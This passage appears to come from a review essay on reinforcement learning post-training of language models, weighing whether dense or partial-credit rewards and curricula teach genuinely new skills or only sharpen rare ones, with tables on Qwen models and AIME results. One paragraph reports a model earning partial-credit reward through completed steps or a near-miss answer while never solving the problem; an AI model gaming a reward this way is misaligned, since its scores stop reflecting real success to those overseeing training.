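Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, reduced the problem to producing one sentence, a line from a film about life and a box of chocolates. One reward was zero unless the exact sentence appeared. The other depended on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target:

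reward = max(0, 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text)

| Starting model | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | Reward for closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The extra information probably helps explain the first row. At a pass rate of 0.48%, the all-or-nothing reward provides about 0.044 bits per attempt. The target has 68 characters, so for outputs of up to that length, the reward for closeness can take 69 values and provide up to 6.1 bits. As with the 20-bit secret, partial credit also lets the model improve before it has found the whole answer.

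Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense, accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces, but their table supports a weaker claim. Qwen3-1.7B had a pass rate of 0.48%, which gives it a 99% chance of producing the sentence at least once in 1,024 attempts, so by the definition used here training sharpened a rare behaviour. The model that never produced the sentence in 10,000 samples didn't learn it with either reward. Getting slightly closer in spelling may not lead a model towards the right words when its output starts out completely different.

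They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem. Its success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% with a reward for the correct answer, and to 92.2% when a larger language model gave partial credit for five steps of the solution. The model's solutions combined these steps in ways that differed from the reference solution. However, the researchers trained and tested on the same problem, so the model could also have memorised that the answer is 117. When they trained the model to avoid the correct answer beforehand, its success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit, although the average reward climbed to about 0.6, the value for completing all five steps or giving a near-miss answer of 118.

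### What each experiment supplied

The successful experiments differ in how much help the designers gave:

| Study | What the model already had | Help with difficult problems |
|---|---|---|
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | single rules and runs of contractions | problems at several levels of difficulty |
| Yuan and colleagues | the separate functions | practice on pairs |
| Sun and colleagues | general programming ability | partial credit or related puzzles |
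| Zhang and colleagues | problems of up to ten operations | problems slightly beyond that range |
| Clay and colleagues | a small chance of success | partial credit based on the answer |

Some of this help takes little work to provide. The program that makes two-function problems can also make four-function ones, and a programmer can write unit tests without knowing how the finished program will work. Partial credit for the AIME problem took much more work, because someone had to solve the problem and divide the solution into steps before the model could learn it. Edit distance reveals even more of the answer, since the reward is calculated from the exact text the model is meant to discover. Neither of these last two methods would help with a problem that nobody has solved.

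Designing a curriculum also takes knowledge. The two sets of intermediate Manufactoria puzzles were about equally hard, but only one led to HAS. A developer who doesn't know what the final solution requires may not be able to tell in advance which exercises will help, though a large and varied training set might include some by luck.

### Composition and invention

A critic could accept these results and still argue that the models invented nothing, because researchers gave them the rules, functions or operations and training only combined them. *OMEGA* supports this view. After reward training, models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem required two skills together. Their scores stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a different kind of strategy. The bouncing-ball models also failed when special starting conditions produced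 perfectly repeating motion, which required a different approach.

Yuan and colleagues reply that people also learn new skills by composing old ones and practising the result until it becomes a single skill. They take this theory from the psychologist John Anderson. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare their macros to the patterns that chess experts recognise and the lemmas that mathematicians reuse. Most algorithms, including Euclid's, are compositions in this sense, and it is difficult to choose a useful combination from an enormous number of useless ones.

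This reply is convincing about what counts as new, but it doesn't show that reward training can find every useful combination. The combinations in these experiments were mostly short, or repeated a pattern the model had already practised. A procedure that needs twenty unfamiliar choices before any of them is rewarded would be much harder to find, even if each choice were simple.

The failures on unfamiliar strategies are also less decisive than they look. *OMEGA* and the bouncing-ball tests left those strategies out of training, and the circuit experiment never required absorption. The near-zero scores therefore show that the models didn't transfer what they had learned to a different kind of solution, but not what would have happened if they had been rewarded for finding one. PREPEND is better evidence of a limit on what the model can learn, because the model trained on the puzzles it failed.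 A test of absorption would include circuits that can't fit within the limit without it, and check whether any of the model's attempts uses it correctly.
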